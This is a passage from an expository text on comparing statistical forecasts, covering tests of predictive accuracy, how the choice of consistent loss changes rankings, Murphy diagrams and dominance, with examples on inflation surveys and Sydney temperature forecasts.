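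The larger model is also at a disadvantage. Suppose the small model always forecasts the true mean wait, 1, while the large one forecasts the average of the last 20 waits. Their expected squared errors are 1 and 1.05, because the average of 20 waits has a variance of 1/20. The small model's loss minus the large model's therefore averages −0.05, but a test of whether the true mean is 1 needs a difference that averages zero when the mean is 1. Clark and West proposed subtracting the squared distance between the two forecasts from the larger model's squared error. Here that distance averages 0.05, so the adjusted difference averages zero. They proved that the adjusted statistic is approximately normal when the small model has no estimated parameters and the large one uses a moving window of fixed length, as in this example.

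An evaluator may not know whether two models coincide at their ideal parameters. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, add a random perturbation to both the numerator and denominator of the test statistic, so no preliminary test is needed.

### Judging the method instead of the model

Clark and West's adjustment makes sense for an economist who wants to know whether a variable has any predictive value. A shop choosing forecasting software has no reason to adjust for the larger model's estimation error, because that error will also affect next month's forecasts. *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2006) therefore tests the forecasting method, including the model, how it is estimated and the choice of data.

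Suppose waiting times have mean 1 and variance 1. One method always forecasts 0.8, and another forecasts the average of the last 25 waits. Both have an expected squared error of 1.04, because the constant is off by 0.2 and the moving average has an estimation variance of 1/25. Under West's hypothesis the second model is better because its ideal forecast is 1, but under Giacomini and White's the methods tie. If the average used only the last 10 waits, the constant would be the better method.

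The statistic for average performance is still the mean loss difference divided by its standard error, but West's extra term drops out because the evaluator no longer treats estimation error as a distortion. Using one loss to fit a model and another to judge it now just raises the method's expected loss. The approach also covers cases where one model contains the other, and forecasts from Bayesian or nonparametric methods.

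Giacomini and White also describe a conditional test, which checks whether variables known in advance predict the difference in loss between two forecasts. The forecasts of 0.5 and 1.5 tied under squared error earlier, so a test of average accuracy should find no difference between them. But someone with the earlier tip about short and long waits knows that 0.5 is better for the short ones and 1.5 for the long ones. Switching between the forecasts accordingly would cut the expected squared error from 1.25 to 0.557.

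In the working-paper version, Giacomini and White (2003) compared three ways of forecasting eight American economic series from 146 monthly variables. For the price indexes, they could not distinguish any of the three from a simple model based on the series' own past. For measures of real activity, a Bayesian method that shrinks coefficients towards simple values did best.

This generality requires the modeller to use a limited window of recent data. If she kept adding data, the estimation error would vanish, and so would the distinction between method and model. Clark and McCracken add that there is little evidence on how many forecasts the test needs, relative to the window length, to be accurate.

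Both approaches need some information about how the forecasters work, which commercial forecasters rarely disclose. For comparisons of models, *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy* (Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga, 2026) avoids this requirement by averaging loss differences over short moving windows and testing the largest average. A window of 20 cases is small relative to most estimation samples, so West's term is small too, as in the first row of the table above. The test's critical values account for the search over many windows.

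In the Philadelphia panel, professional forecasters beat simple statistical forecasts mainly in recessions and did about equally well in calmer times. A test on the average over all quarters can miss such short episodes. The method used here is better at detecting them than at detecting small advantages that last throughout the sample.

### How the loss affects power

The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real difference. Tests based on different losses can have very different power, even when the losses have the same target, because the losses weight the cases differently.

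Patton and Sheppard (2007), in *Evaluating Volatility and Correlation Forecasts*, concluded from simulations that QLIKE has the greatest power among the losses that are robust to noisy measures of volatility. Many researchers have followed their advice. *Volatility forecasting with machine learning and intraday commonality* (2022) puts more weight on QLIKE than on squared error for this reason.

To see where the advantage comes from, suppose returns are normal and the squared return is the outcome. One forecaster reports the true variance and the other always reports a variance 20% too high. The table gives the number of independent days needed for an expected test statistic of 2.

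| Variance of returns | Days when the second forecaster is wrong | Squared error | QLIKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | all | 800 | 910 |
| Ten times higher on 10% of days | all | 6,800 | 910 |
| Ten times higher on 10% of days | turbulent days only | 8,000 | 9,100 |

Squared error gives a slightly more powerful test than QLIKE when variance is constant. When volatility varies, turbulent days dominate the comparison under squared error, as in the earlier example of a crisis day, whereas QLIKE weights every day equally. But if the second forecaster goes wrong only in turbulent periods, the calm days provide no evidence against her, and QLIKE loses its power advantage.

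Higher power also doesn't justify choosing a loss with the wrong target. In one of Patton and Sheppard's simulations, with sudden bursts of volatility, the optimal forecast was 0.35 times the true variance under absolute error and 6.7 times under squared relative error, even when volatility was measured with five-minute returns. Given enough data, a Diebold–Mariano test with either loss would rank a badly wrong forecast significantly above the correct one.

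The choice of loss can also change what is being forecast in less obvious ways. *Information Flow and Market Risk* uses QLIKE on variances for its main comparisons and squared error on volatility, the square root of the variance, for secondary Diebold–Mariano tests. QLIKE there favors forecasts of the mean of squared volatility, while squared error favors forecasts of the mean of volatility itself, so the two tests could disagree without either being wrong.

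No loss is the most powerful in every setting. *Evaluating Range Value at Risk Forecasts* (2019) compares forecasts of an average of quantiles between two levels, using four losses consistent for the same target. For the average between the 10% and 90% quantiles, one loss detected the better of two forecasters in 30% of simulations and another in 62%. For an average over the tail between the 1% and 5% quantiles, the loss that had done best detected a difference in only 39% of simulations, while each of the other three did so in at least 87%. An evaluator who tries several losses and reports the most significant result therefore no longer has a 5% test. (Comparing forecasts under a whole family of losses at once is a separate problem, which the next section covers.)

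### Many comparisons at once

The same difficulty arises when evaluators compare forecasts for many variables, places and horizons. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% false rejection rate, the chance of at least one false rejection is 64%. Pohle and colleagues argue that the resulting tables of p-values are often "essentially useless", and that a p-value doesn't show how large the improvement is.

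A skill score is the percentage by which a forecast reduces the average loss of a benchmark. For the waiting times, the median forecast has a skill score of 5.8% over the mean forecast under absolute error. Pohle and colleagues report skill scores with a confidence band, which they build by resampling blocks of consecutive cases. The band contains all the true skill scores at once with a chosen probability. The evaluator still has to choose a consistent loss first, because the band measures only sampling uncertainty.

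In one application, they compared economic models whose parameters change over time with constant-parameter models. The changing parameters improved skill by about 15% at the shortest horizon for forecasts of the joint distribution of growth, inflation and interest rates. With bands that covered all horizons, the gain was significant only up to three quarters ahead. Allowing for serial dependence doubled the width of the usual intervals, and covering all horizons widened them considerably more.

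Their other application compares forecasts of temperatures at 35,200 points across Europe in 2022. The benchmark was the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Its competitor was Pangu-Weather, a machine-learning model, combined with a statistical method for estimating its uncertainty. Pangu-Weather with this method was significantly better at the 10% level up to about 100 hours ahead, while the physics-based forecasts were more accurate beyond 150 hours.

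## Why losses with the same target can still disagree

A Diebold–Mariano test compares two forecasters under one loss, but infinitely many losses are consistent for the mean, and the choice among them can change which forecaster wins. For example, forecasts of 0.5 and 1.5 for the mean waiting time tied under squared error, but 1.5 won under QLIKE, which is also consistent for the mean. Consistency guarantees that the true mean beats both forecasts, but it does not determine which of the two imperfect forecasts ranks higher.

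### When all consistent losses agree

Patton proved that the ranking by squared error holds for every Bregman loss if three conditions are met:

- One forecaster knows everything that the other knows, and the extra knowledge changes her forecasts.
- Neither forecast contains estimation error.
- Both forecasters' models are correct, so each reports the true mean given what she knows.

He proved matching results for quantiles and for forecasts of whole distributions.

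The argument for the mean is short. If a forecast X is the true mean given the forecaster's information, her errors average zero among all cases with the same forecast. The term φ′(X)(Y − X) in the Bregman formula then averages zero too, which leaves

expected loss = E[φ(Y)] − E[φ(X)].

The first term is the same for every forecaster, so the one with the larger average of φ(X) wins. Each of the less informed forecaster's forecasts is the average of the better-informed one's forecasts over cases the less informed one can't tell apart. Since φ is convex, averaging forecasts before applying φ can't raise the average of φ(X). The better-informed forecaster therefore does at least as well for any convex φ.

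In the earlier example with a tip about short and long waits, the informed forecaster forecasts either 0.307 or 1.693, and her rival always forecasts 1. For squared error, the average of φ(X) is 1.480 for her and 1 for her rival. For QLIKE, it is 0.327 for her and 0 for her rival. Her advantage is the difference between the two averages, which is 0.480 under squared error and 0.327 under QLIKE.

Patton's conditions are stricter than they need to be. Tsyplakov showed in 2014 that a forecaster who correctly uses her information beats any rival who has no more information, however bad the rival's model is. Her forecast is the target given what she knows, and every consistent loss has its smallest expected value there. Consistent losses can therefore rank two forecasters differently only if the better-informed one makes mistakes or each knows something the other doesn't.

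### How rankings flip

Suppose the forecaster with the tip subtracts 0.25 from both of her forecasts, which become 0.057 and 1.443. Under squared error she still beats the rival who always forecasts 1, with an expected loss of 0.582 against 1.000. Under QLIKE she loses, with 1.612 against 0.577, because QLIKE depends on the ratio of the outcome to the forecast, and her forecast for short waits is now less than a fifth of their mean.

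Patton's examples use a variable that behaves roughly like an interest rate. Its next value is 1 plus a weighted sum of its last five values, with weights 0.8, 0.3, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, plus normal noise with variance 1. He compares forecasts under the exponential family of Bregman losses, which has a parameter *a* that puts more weight on errors at high forecasts when it is positive and on errors at low forecasts when it is negative.

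Forecasters who use the last one, two or five values, with the correct coefficients for that much information, satisfy all three conditions. Their expected squared errors are about 1.21, 1.18 and 1, and their ranking is the same for every a.

Patton then compares two wrong models. The random walk forecasts that the next value will equal the last, and the two-period average forecasts the mean of the last two values. The random walk has the lower squared-error loss, about 1.31 versus 1.34, but the two-period average has the lower exponential loss when a is above about 0.4 or below about −0.4. Both forecasts stray too far from the long-run mean, the random walk slightly more so. Exponential losses with a large positive or negative a penalize this heavily because they put most of their weight on extreme forecasts.

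Estimation error has a similar effect. Patton had two forecasters estimate their coefficients by least squares from only the latest 36 observations. One used five past values, the correct number, and the other used two. In 10,000 simulated periods, the five-value model had the lower average loss when a was near zero. When a was above about 0.4 or below about −0.4, the two-value model had the lower average loss, because it has three fewer coefficients to estimate.

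To violate only the condition on information, he uses a different variable, the sum of two independent influences and normal noise with variance 1. One influence adds 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the other is a rare crisis that subtracts 5 with probability 5%. The "local" forecaster sees only the regular influence, and the "crisis" forecaster sees only the rare one. Both use their information perfectly, and their expected losses follow from the formula above.

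| Loss | Local forecaster | Crisis forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, a = −0.5 | 5.72 | 3.46 |
| Squared error | 2.19 | 2.00 |
| Exponential, a = 0.5 | 1.79 | 2.12 |

A negative *a* puts the weight on low forecasts, where advance notice of a crisis is valuable. The ranking changes at about *a* = 0.12.

Rankings of quantile forecasts can also reverse when the loss changes. In a simulation that resembles daily share returns, one forecaster tracked the changing mean and another the changing volatility. For the 5% quantile, the volatility forecaster won under every loss Patton tried. For the 25% quantile, the winner changed at a loss very close to the ordinary quantile loss.

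### Professionals against households

In an example with real data, Patton compares two median forecasts of US consumer price inflation one year ahead, one from the Philadelphia Fed's panel of professionals and the other from the University of Michigan's survey of households. The data cover 136 quarters, from the third quarter of 1982 to the second quarter of 2016. Inflation averaged 2.76%, and both groups forecast 3.16% on average. The professionals' forecasts varied almost twice as much, with a standard deviation of 1.28 percentage points against 0.69 for households.

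The professionals' forecasts did slightly better than the households' under squared error. The households' forecasts did better under exponential losses with a above about 0.5, and under losses built from φ(z) = |z|ᵏ with k above about 3.5 (squared error is k = 2). A likely reason is that the professionals' highest forecast was 8.1% and the households' was 6.9%, while inflation never exceeded 6.3%. Losses with a large a or k penalize such overshooting most.

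Some comparisons between individual professional forecasters depend more on the choice of loss than others. Forecaster 20, whose forecasts averaged 3.4%, beat forecaster 506, whose forecasts averaged 1.6%, when the loss penalized under-forecasting more heavily, but the ranking reversed when it penalized over-forecasting more heavily. Forecaster 510 beat forecaster 506 under every loss in both families.

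### One elementary loss for each decision

Testing forecasts on two families of losses still leaves infinitely many losses untested. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, reduced the problem to checking a one-parameter family of simple losses, each tied to one decision.

Take the company from the section on expectiles, which invests whenever its forecast x exceeds the project's cost, here called θ, and leave out taxes. If forecast and outcome lie on the same side of θ, the decision was right. Otherwise the company either made a loss or missed a profit, of size |y − θ| in both cases. Its regret is the elementary loss for the threshold θ:

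L_θ(x, y) = |y − θ| if θ lies between x and y, and 0 otherwise.

Ehm and colleagues proved that every consistent loss for the mean is a weighted sum of these. For smooth φ,

L(x, y) = ∫ φ″(θ) L_θ(x, y) dθ.

With squared error, for example, φ″ is 2, so a forecast of 1 for an outcome of 3 has a loss of ∫₁³ 2(3 − θ) dθ = 4. The weights determine how much each decision counts toward the loss.

| Loss for the mean | Weight on threshold θ |
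|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 |
| Poisson | 1/θ |
| QLIKE | 1/θ² |
| Exponential | 2e^(aθ) |
| Bernoulli, for probabilities | 1/(θ(1 − θ)) |

QLIKE weights a threshold of 0.06 about 280 times as heavily as a threshold of 1, which is why the forecast of 0.057 for short waits had such a large loss.

For the α-quantile, the decision is whether to bet that the outcome will exceed θ. The elementary loss is α for passing up a winning bet and 1 − α for making a losing one, however far the outcome is from θ. A bettor who stakes 1 and gets 4 back if she wins should bet when her 75% quantile is above θ. For expectiles, the decision is the company's investment decision with taxes included again. Taggart extended the result to Huber means, where the elementary loss is |y − θ| capped at the Huber threshold δ.

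### Murphy diagrams and dominance

A Murphy diagram plots each forecaster's average elementary loss against θ. Ehm and colleagues named it after Allan Murphy, who drew similar diagrams for weather probabilities in 1977. The table gives some points on the curves for three constant forecasts of the waiting time.

| Threshold θ | Forecast 0.5 | Forecast 1 | Forecast 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
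| 0.75 | 0.472 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 1.25 | 0.287 | 0.287 | 0.537 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |

At a threshold of 0.25 or 2, all three forecasts lead to the same decision. The forecast of 0.5 causes wrong decisions only for thresholds between 0.5 and 1, and the forecast of 1.5 only for thresholds between 1 and 1.5. The extra area under the curve is the same for both, so these two forecasts tie under squared error, which weights all thresholds equally. QLIKE gives more weight to the lower range, so the forecast of 1.5 scores better under it.

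One forecaster dominates another if her curve is never above the other's. Her expected loss is then no higher under any consistent loss, because every consistent loss is a weighted sum of elementary losses with nonnegative weights. The forecast of 1 dominates the other two, and neither of those dominates the other. One forecast also dominates another if both are always on the same side of the target and the first is always closer, so 0.5 dominates 0.25.

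With real data, the evaluator needs to check only finitely many thresholds. For the mean, the difference between two forecasters' curves is a straight line between neighbouring forecast values, so she checks every value either forecaster issued and the point just below it.

Often neither forecast dominates the other. Ehm and colleagues examined artificial data, designed to resemble a web survey about world events, in which ten forecasters gave probabilities for 21 events. One forecaster dominated the other in only 3 of the 45 pairs. In real data, however, the Philadelphia panel's probabilities of a recession in the current quarter had a lower average loss at every threshold than those of a statistical model that used the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates.

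In 129 quarters of data, the curves for the two inflation surveys crossed. The professionals did better at low thresholds and the households at high ones, probably because the households' forecasts better matched the high inflation rates before 1992. But the 95% confidence bands for the difference included zero at every threshold. The reversals that Patton found do occur in the sample, but neither ranking is strong evidence about which survey will do better over the next 30 years.

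### Human and automated forecasts for Sydney

Taggart compared two sets of forecasts of the daily maximum temperature at Sydney's Observatory Hill, issued one day ahead between July 2018 and June 2020. An automated system at the Bureau of Meteorology produced one set by blending weather models. The Bureau's meteorologists, who could see the automated forecasts, produced the other. He assumed that both sets targeted the Huber mean with δ = 3 °C and that the days were independent.

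Under Huber loss, the meteorologists had the lower average loss (p = 0.00065). Under another loss for the same Huber mean, an exponential one with φ″(θ) proportional to e^(2θ), the automated system had the lower average loss (p = 0.333).

Huber loss weights all thresholds equally. Under the exponential loss, the weight grows more than sevenfold with every degree, so a threshold of 40 °C counts about ten trillion times as much as one of 25 °C. A few very hot days therefore determine the average loss. One such day was 19 December 2019, when the meteorologists forecast 40.4 °C, the automated system forecast 35.4 °C, and the temperature reached 39.3 °C.

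| Forecast | Error | Huber loss | Exponential loss, relative to the automated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meteorologists, 40.4 °C | 1.1 too high | 0.6 | 11.9 |
| Automated system, 35.4 °C | 3.9 too low | 7.2 | 1 |

The meteorologists' forecast would have misled only people with a threshold between 39.3 and 40.4 °C, while the automated forecast would have misled anyone with a threshold between 35.4 and 39.3 °C. The first range is narrower, but the exponential weights make it count far more.

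The two tests conflict less sharply than the averages do. We would expect a p-value of 0.333 when a few days carry nearly all the weight, and it gives little reason to prefer the automated system. Emphasising heat does not by itself favour automation either. Taggart also tried a loss whose weight is constant between 5 and 35 °C and rises by 1 for every degree beyond either end, and the meteorologists did better again, with a p-value of 0.0015.

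The Murphy diagram gave the Bureau more useful information than any of the three averages. Neither set of forecasts dominated the other. For decision thresholds below about 28 °C, replacing the official forecasts with the automated ones would have made a negligible difference. From the high 20s to the mid-30s, and possibly beyond, the official forecasts led to better decisions, which suggests that meteorologists' time is best spent on forecasts in that range.

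### Conditions for dominance and tests of it

Krüger and Ziegel looked for conditions that guarantee dominance when neither forecaster knows everything the other knows. If both forecasts are auto-calibrated, one dominates exactly when it is larger in convex order, meaning that the average of φ(X), where X is the forecast, is at least as large as the other's for every convex φ. For example, suppose an outcome is the sum of four independent parts with the same distribution and mean zero. A forecaster who knows two of the parts dominates one who knows only one of the other two, although their information doesn't overlap.

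To do better at every threshold, a forecaster needs forecasts with a larger variance, but a larger variance alone is not enough. In Patton's crisis example, the crisis forecaster's forecasts have a variance of 1.19 and the local forecaster's have a variance of 1. But the crisis forecaster never forecasts more than 0, while the local forecaster sometimes forecasts 0.75, so the local forecaster does better at thresholds between 0 and 0.75. For normally distributed forecasts with the same mean, a larger variance is enough.

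Miscalibrated forecasts can dominate too. If two forecasters start from the same correct mean and each adds independent, symmetric noise, the one with smaller noise dominates. One example is two methods of estimating the same correct model. When forecast and outcome are jointly normal, a forecast can dominate its rival by varying less and moving more closely with the outcome.

Krüger and Ziegel applied the last condition to forecasts of the US GDP deflator, a broad price index, from 1984 to early 2018. The Philadelphia panel's forecasts for the current quarter had a lower standard deviation than random walk forecasts (0.92 against 1.16) and a higher covariance with actual inflation (0.76 against 0.63), so the theory implies that the panel dominates. They checked this with a test that resamples blocks of the data and takes dominance as the null hypothesis.

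| Hypothesis, current quarter | p-value |
|---|---|
| Panel dominates random walk | 1.000 |
| Random walk dominates panel | 0.031 |
| Panel dominates average of last four values | 0.911 |
| Average of last four values dominates panel | 0.435 |

A high p-value means that the data are consistent with dominance, which is weaker than evidence for it. The panel's mean squared error was a quarter lower than that of the four-value average (0.665 against 0.886), yet the test did not reject dominance in either direction.

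The result was clearer for the volatility of the Dow Jones index on 3,580 days. One model used the VIX, an index of expected volatility computed from option prices, and the other used past absolute returns. Tests did not reject calibration for either model. The VIX forecasts explained 64% of the variation in the logarithm of measured volatility, and the past-returns forecasts explained 48%. The dominance test rejected, at the 1% level, the hypothesis that the past-returns model dominated the VIX model, but it did not reject the reverse.

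Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, add results for curves that cross. They use the Lorenz curve, which shows the share of the total forecast amount that falls on the lowest 10%, 20% and so on of the forecasts. For calibrated forecasts of positive outcomes, the Lorenz curves cross as often as the Murphy curves, and if they cross once, one forecaster can still win under a subclass of Bregman losses. Delong and Wüthrich also warn against ranking forecasters by the Gini index, a one-number summary of the Lorenz curve that insurers often use. The index amounts to a loss whose weights depend on the forecaster's own forecasts, so it scores each forecaster with a different loss.

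### Splitting the average loss

The split of average loss into uncertainty, miscalibration and resolution, which the workers' compensation example used, helps to explain a reversal. (Recent papers often call resolution "discrimination".) Let R be the recalibrated forecast, which is the mean outcome among all cases with the same forecast X, and let μ be the overall mean. Delong and Wüthrich proved that for every Bregman loss

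miscalibration = E[L(X, R)] and resolution = E[L(μ, R)].

Both parts are average losses with R in place of the outcome, so both depend on the choice of φ. The table shows both parts for the forecaster who has the tip but forecasts 0.25 too low.

| Loss | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Resolution | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.480 | 0.582 |
| QLIKE | 0.577 | 1.362 | 0.327 | 1.612 |

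The constant forecast's loss again equals the uncertainty. The tip reduces squared error by far more than the bias increases it, but under QLIKE the bias adds four times as much loss as the tip removes. This shows that the forecaster has useful information and needs only a correction of 0.25 to win under both losses.

Dimitriadis and Puke recently supplied the first tests of whether a difference in one of these parts is larger than chance would produce. They estimate the recalibrated forecast with a straight-line regression of outcomes on forecasts, fitted with the same loss used to compare the forecasts. Such a line can reproduce the original forecasts (intercept 0, slope 1) or any constant (slope 0), so the fitted line never does worse than either. Both estimated parts are therefore never negative, which some other recalibration methods don't guarantee.

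In large samples, the estimated parts for two forecasters are jointly normal around their true values. Error in the fitted line doesn't affect this distribution to first order, for the same reason that West's correction vanishes when fitting and evaluation use the same loss. The joint normality fails if a true part is exactly zero, as for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Dimitriadis and Puke adjust the p-values to cover that case, which can make the tests too cautious.

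In these tests, the professionals had significantly higher resolution than the households, although the two groups were similarly calibrated and their average losses did not differ significantly. A comparison of total loss combines the noise from calibration and resolution, so it can miss a difference in only one of them.

The split also exposes a problem in bank supervision. Dimitriadis and Puke compared forecasts of the 1% quantile of daily returns on S&P 500 futures from the two models in the earlier volatility example and from historical simulation, which takes the 1% quantile of the past 250 daily returns. The uncertainty was 5.579 for all three.

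| Model | Average quantile loss | Miscalibration | Resolution | p-value, calibration test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 | 0.003 |
| GARCH | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 | 0.006 |
| Historical simulation | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 | 0.321 |

Only historical simulation passed the calibration test, although its loss was more than a quarter higher than HAR's. It reacts slowly to a crisis, but a supervisor who checks only calibration would accept it and reject the other two.

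### One announced loss, or all of them

Patton argues for announcing one specific loss, and not just the target, mainly because forecasters' models may be imperfect. Suppose Y is X² plus noise, where X is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, and a forecaster wrongly fits a straight line. The best line depends on the loss, even among losses with the same target.

| Loss | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|
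| Exponential, a = −0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Squared error | 0 | 2 |
| Exponential, a = 0.25 | −3 | 4 |

The line fits low values of X better when a is negative and high values better when a is positive. A forecaster who knows only that the evaluator wants a mean can't tell which line to use. Patton also objects to averaging a forecaster's results over several losses, since this can hide a real advantage under the loss that matters. He doesn't say which consistent loss to announce, because the answer depends on the data and the purpose.

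Ehm and colleagues endorse Patton's advice and say that an evaluator who rewards forecasters should disclose the loss. The competition platform Kaggle does so before each contest. But in many settings no single loss is available. A national weather service has many kinds of users, a company may keep its costs confidential, and a researcher developing a general method has no particular decision in mind. Ehm and colleagues recommend naming the target and drawing a Murphy diagram in these cases.

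The two recommendations suit different circumstances. A shop with known costs should announce the loss that matches its one decision. The Sydney forecasts serve thousands of people with different thresholds, and any single average would have hidden that the meteorologists helped mainly on hot days. But when the curves cross, the diagram doesn't show an overall winner, and a forecaster with an imperfect model still doesn't know which thresholds to favour.

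An evaluator can combine elementary losses by choosing the weights on the thresholds first and then announcing the resulting loss. Taggart built a loss this way, with extra weight below 5 °C and above 35 °C to reflect a stated concern about dangerous weather. Few users would knowingly choose weights that grow sevenfold with every degree. This approach works for means, quantiles, expectiles and Huber means. Ehm and colleagues point out that no comparably simple set of elementary losses seems to exist for probabilities of three or more categories, so an evaluator of such forecasts has no single curve to inspect.
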